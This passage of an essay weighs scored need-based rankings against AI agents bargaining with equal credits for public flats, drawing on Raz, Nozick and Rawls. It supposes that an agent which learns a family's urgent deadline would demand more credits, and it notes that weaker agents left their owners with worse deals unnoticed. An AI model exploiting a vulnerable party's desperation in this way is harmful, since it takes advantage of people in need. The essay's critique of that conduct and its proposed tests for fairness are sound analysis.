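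Even with complete files, a southern household might think that waiting time should count for more. It would have little ground for refusing to recognise the list if an elected council had chosen the criteria openly and could change them next year. But if a supplier had chosen them without the council ever seeing them, the household could accept every fact in its file and still object that nobody had given the supplier the right to decide.

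Any ranking by need will contain mistakes, so the legitimacy of a scored ranking depends partly on families being able to appeal. Raz's test gives the best case for the ranking's authority, because an accurate and correctable ranking compares 100 families better than any one of them could. A scored ranking is also the easiest of these procedures to defend when families' needs differ, as long as the city publishes its criteria.

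### Agents that bargain for the flats

The city could also give each household 100 credits and an AI agent to bid and trade on its behalf. The start is equal, everyone agrees to take part, and a family that wants a garden more than an extra room can bargain for one. This resembles the free exchange from a just start that Nozick defended.

Equal credits don't make the bargaining equal, though. Rawls's gamblers make bets that favour neither side, but a strong agent bargaining with a weak one can expect to gain. In Project Deal, the owners of weaker agents got worse prices without noticing. If northern households could afford better agents, they might end up with 28 flats without having greater need, and southern families might be content with agents that had failed them.

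The most desperate families would also give up the most credits in bargaining. A family that must leave its hostel by Friday can't hold out for a better deal, and an agent on the other side that learns this can demand more credits. Rawls writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". The family's agreement to take part does not remove this objection, because the family has no better option.

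The city could test whether the agents caused the gap by rerunning the bargaining with the agents reassigned at random. If the advantage moved with the stronger agents, the households' wishes had not decided who got the flats. The city could then give everyone the same agent and hide each family's deadline from the others. With those changes, an unequal result would better reflect what people chose. The flats would still go to the families that bargained for them, not necessarily those that needed them most, so the council would have to decide openly that it wanted to let public housing this way.
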